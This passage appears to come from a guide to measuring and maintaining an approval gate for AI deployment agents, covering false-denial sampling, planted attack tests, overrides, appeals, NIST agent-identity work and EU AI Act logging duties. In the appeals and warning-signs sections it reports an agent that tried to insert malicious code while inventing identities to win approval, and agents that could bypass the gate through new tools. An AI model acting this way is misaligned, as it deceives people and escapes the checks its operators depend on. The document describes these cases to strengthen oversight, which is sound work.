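The roughly 3,000 error-free legitimate requests needed to show a false denial rate below 0.1% should be a random sample that these people have reviewed. One error raises the required sample to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Most of these reviews can be brief, because an allowed request can't be a false denial and reviewers only need to confirm that it was legitimate. They can spend most of their time on the denied requests.

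Estimating the false-denial rate from a sample of denials is often quicker. Suppose the gate denied 1,200 requests last month, and reviewers found that 196 of a random 200 were legitimate. That implies about 1,176 false denials among roughly 300,000 legitimate requests, or 0.39%. The estimate would barely change if reviewers misjudged a few cases, because almost every denial is false at this base rate. But if they found 60 harmful requests among the 200, the company would learn that it faces about 360 attacks a month instead of the 30 it assumed.

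For actions that are easy to reverse, the company can measure some of the gate's mistakes directly. Lenders sometimes approve a small random share of the applicants they would normally reject, to see how many repay. The company could likewise let through one in 50 of the trial releases that the gate would have stopped for a behaviour score alone, and watch the results closely. It should never do this when a required check has failed.

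### Planting tests to find false passes

Random samples are nearly useless for measuring false passes when harmful requests are rare. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful and the gate stops 95% of those, a random sample of 3,000 allowed requests has about a 1.5% chance of including a false pass. Reviewers would have to examine about 200,000 allowed requests on average to find one, which would take about 6,700 hours at two minutes per request.

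The company therefore needs planted tests, which are staged attacks sent through its own gate. If the gate catches all 50, the same calculation as for zero alerts supports a detection rate of at least 94% (0.05^(1/50)) with 95% confidence. With one miss, the lower bound falls to 91%. Both figures apply only to attacks like those planted. Testing with 50 swapped files doesn't show how the gate handles an agent that follows instructions on a web page. Repeating the same attack also adds little evidence. If the 50 catches came from five attacks run ten times each, there may be only five independent results, which would lower the bound to 55%.

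A round of tests could work like this:

1. People who didn't build the gate write the tests, based on recent attacks and the company's own near misses.
2. They enter a hash of the full test list in the log, so that nobody can later leave out the failures.
3. They send the tests among ordinary requests, without telling the reviewers.
4. A separate block behind the gate recognises the tests and stops any that get through.
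5. They label the tests in the log afterwards, which keeps them out of the behaviour baseline and the count of real attacks.

The tests have to change over time, because engineers will adjust the gate to catch the ones it missed. Reviewers also have to treat every suspicious request as real. If they get used to dismissing odd requests as tests, they are more likely to miss a real attack.

Planted tests can also measure the reviewers, if they are rare. If every fifth request in the queue is a staged attack, reviewers will pay more attention than usual, and the company will underestimate how many real attacks they miss. The overall share of attacks stopped is the share the gate quarantines multiplied by the share of those that reviewers refuse. If the gate quarantines 95% of attacks and reviewers refuse 90% of those, together they stop about 86%.

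### Warning signs

Between tests, a few changes in the logs can reveal that the gate is getting weaker. Each can also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides are rising | One rule is out of date | Overrides for each rule and team |
| A reviewer approves everything | No harmful request has come up | Time spent on each review, and results on planted tests |
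| Thresholds change soon after complaints | The complaints were justified | The effect on past decisions and planted tests |
| Fewer actions of one type reach the gate | Agents are doing less of that work | The tool's own log of completed actions |

Approving every flagged request is weak evidence that a reviewer is inattentive. If each request has a 0.94% chance of being harmful, a batch of 100 has about a 39% chance of containing no harmful requests, so approving all 100 may be correct. Inattention is a more likely explanation if the reviewer also spends four seconds on each request or approves planted attacks.

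NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that approving requests by reflex also undermines accountability. It compares agents that ask for approval too often to attackers who send so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. The record will still have a person's name on it, but nobody will have really considered the request.

Bypasses often begin with a new tool. Suppose engineers give the deployment agents a tool that edits the billing program's settings. The agents may then be able to change how customers are charged without making a release. The gate would receive fewer requests, but its error rates would look as good as before. Whenever the company adds a tool, it should compare the full list of tools with the list of gated actions.

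### Changing a threshold

Complaints are a good reason to examine a threshold but a poor reason to change it immediately. The gate's stored records let the company test a proposal first:

1. The person proposing the change writes down the reason and the expected effect.
2. An engineer applies the new threshold to last month's decisions and the latest planted tests.
3. The manager accountable for the costs approves or rejects it, together with someone whose work the gate doesn't delay.
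4. The gate logs the new version, the approvals and the start date.
5. After two weeks, the company compares the results with the prediction and restores the old version if they are worse.

Suppose a company wants to cut the number of behaviour flags from 30 a day to 15. That would avoid 450 reviews a month and save $6,750 at $15 each. But on the same 50 planted tests, the gate catches 41 attacks with the new cut-off, down from 46. If real attacks resemble the tests and reviewers are accurate, missing another 10% of the 30 harmful requests a month would cost $60,000. This estimate rests on only five lost detections, but the company should still reject the change, because even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about 3%, implies a loss of roughly $20,000.

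The limits on who may edit the cost figures should also cover the thresholds. People can weaken the gate in other ways, such as retraining the detector or exempting a group of agents, so those changes need the same limits.

### Emergency overrides

An override lets a named person carry out one action despite the gate's decision. It should expire soon, cover only the exact request and require approval from a second person whenever one is available. The person who made the request shouldn't approve it. The log should keep the original decision and add the override, so auditors can count how often people overrule each check.

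On the next working day, someone who wasn't involved should decide whether the override was justified. If the rule was wrong, the company should correct it, because repeated overrides teach people that the rule is optional. If the override was wrong, the company should reverse the action where it can and review other decisions by the same person. A good outcome isn't enough to justify an override, since most unsafe shortcuts cause no damage.

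### Appeals and release from quarantine

The people responsible for a refused request need a way to challenge the refusal, and so do outsiders it affects, such as a customer whose refund the gate denied. The refusal should give a reason they can act on, such as an expired certificate, but it shouldn't reveal the exact cut-off for a behaviour score, because an attacker could then stay just below it.

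Someone who didn't make the original decision should decide the appeal by a fixed deadline. The appeal should come from a verified person, because an agent may try to influence whoever decides it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an agent in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to approve it. An agent can supply evidence for an appeal, but a well-written explanation doesn't replace a missing signature.

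Successful appeals reveal false denials, but the number of appeals is a poor measure of the false denial rate. People appeal mainly when a refusal causes them serious problems and they expect to win. An agent may also find another way to finish the task, so a false denial can go unappealed.

Release from quarantine should depend on what the company has quarantined:

| In quarantine | Before release | If nobody decides in time |
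|---|---|---|
| An action | Find the cause of the flag, renew expired evidence and send the request through the gate again | The request expires |
| A file | Confirm its source and hash, and rebuild it if there is doubt | It stays blocked |
| An agent | Restore reviewed software and instructions, inspect its memory, issue new credentials and restart it with narrower rights | It stays suspended |

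No quarantine should end in automatic approval, because an attacker could then flood the queue and wait for approval. The person who releases an item has to record what the examination found, in more detail than "looks fine", so that an auditor can check it.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has been working on guidance for agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), was open for public comment from 5 February to 2 April. The NCCoE asked how to make logs of agents' actions and intent tamper-proof and verifiable, and how to tie each action to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. The proposed work also includes tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, which would help an auditor investigate cases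 like the forty bad orders.

Logging intent is the hardest of these, because even a tamper-proof record can't show whether the agent declared its intent honestly.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes a conference session scheduled for 10 November on the project's next steps. In September, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and operations, FedScoop reports. This setting is close to the deployment agents' work. The centre has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.

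On 27 October, NIST published ten design tenets. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for an identity for each agent, temporary and revocable access, human involvement for higher-stakes actions, and a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It has not yet published its planned practice guide with example systems, so for now companies can use the tenets only as design goals.

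The concept paper's questions cover who acted, with what authority and how to prove it, but not how often the gate may be wrong. A company could therefore answer them all well and still refuse hundreds of legitimate requests a day.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system reaches the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

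The Act also requires human oversight. Under Article 14 of the version adopted in 2024, a high-risk system's design must let people understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Articles 19 and 26 require the providers and users of these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

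These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, and the amended *Article 113* sets two dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

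The original date for the Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes.

An agent that releases ordinary billing software probably falls outside both groups, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness would normally fall within Annex III. For the credit agent, an approval button is weak evidence of effective oversight if reviewers approve everything. Results from planted tests would be stronger evidence. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a hash chain or a record that lets someone repeat each decision, so a company may need to keep more than the article specifies.

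### Full logs and data minimisation

A log complete enough to repeat every decision can contain customers' messages, account numbers and medical details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose and to keep it no longer than they need it. NIST warns that logs are also among the places where people often leave passwords and access tokens unprotected.

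The company can reduce the problem by recording less about each person. McMullen points out that most decisions need one fact rather than a whole file. For a refund, the order system could sign the statement "this refund is within the remaining amount" and leave out the purchase history. An auditor could then verify that the statement came from the order system, but would need access to that system to repeat the calculation.

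If the company has to keep evidence, it can store the data outside the tamper-evident log and put only a hash in the log. It can then delete the data later without breaking the chain. But a plain hash offers little privacy when there are few possible values. For example, there are only a million possible refunds up to $10,000, counted in cents, and a computer can hash them all in about a second to find the match. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the company stores that number with the data and deletes both together.

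However, nobody can fully repeat a decision after its evidence is deleted. The company could keep complete evidence for six months and then retain it only for overrides, open appeals, suspected attacks and a random sample of ordinary decisions. It should choose the sample before deleting anything. If it kept only the suspicious cases, later auditors would have no ordinary requests for measuring false denials.
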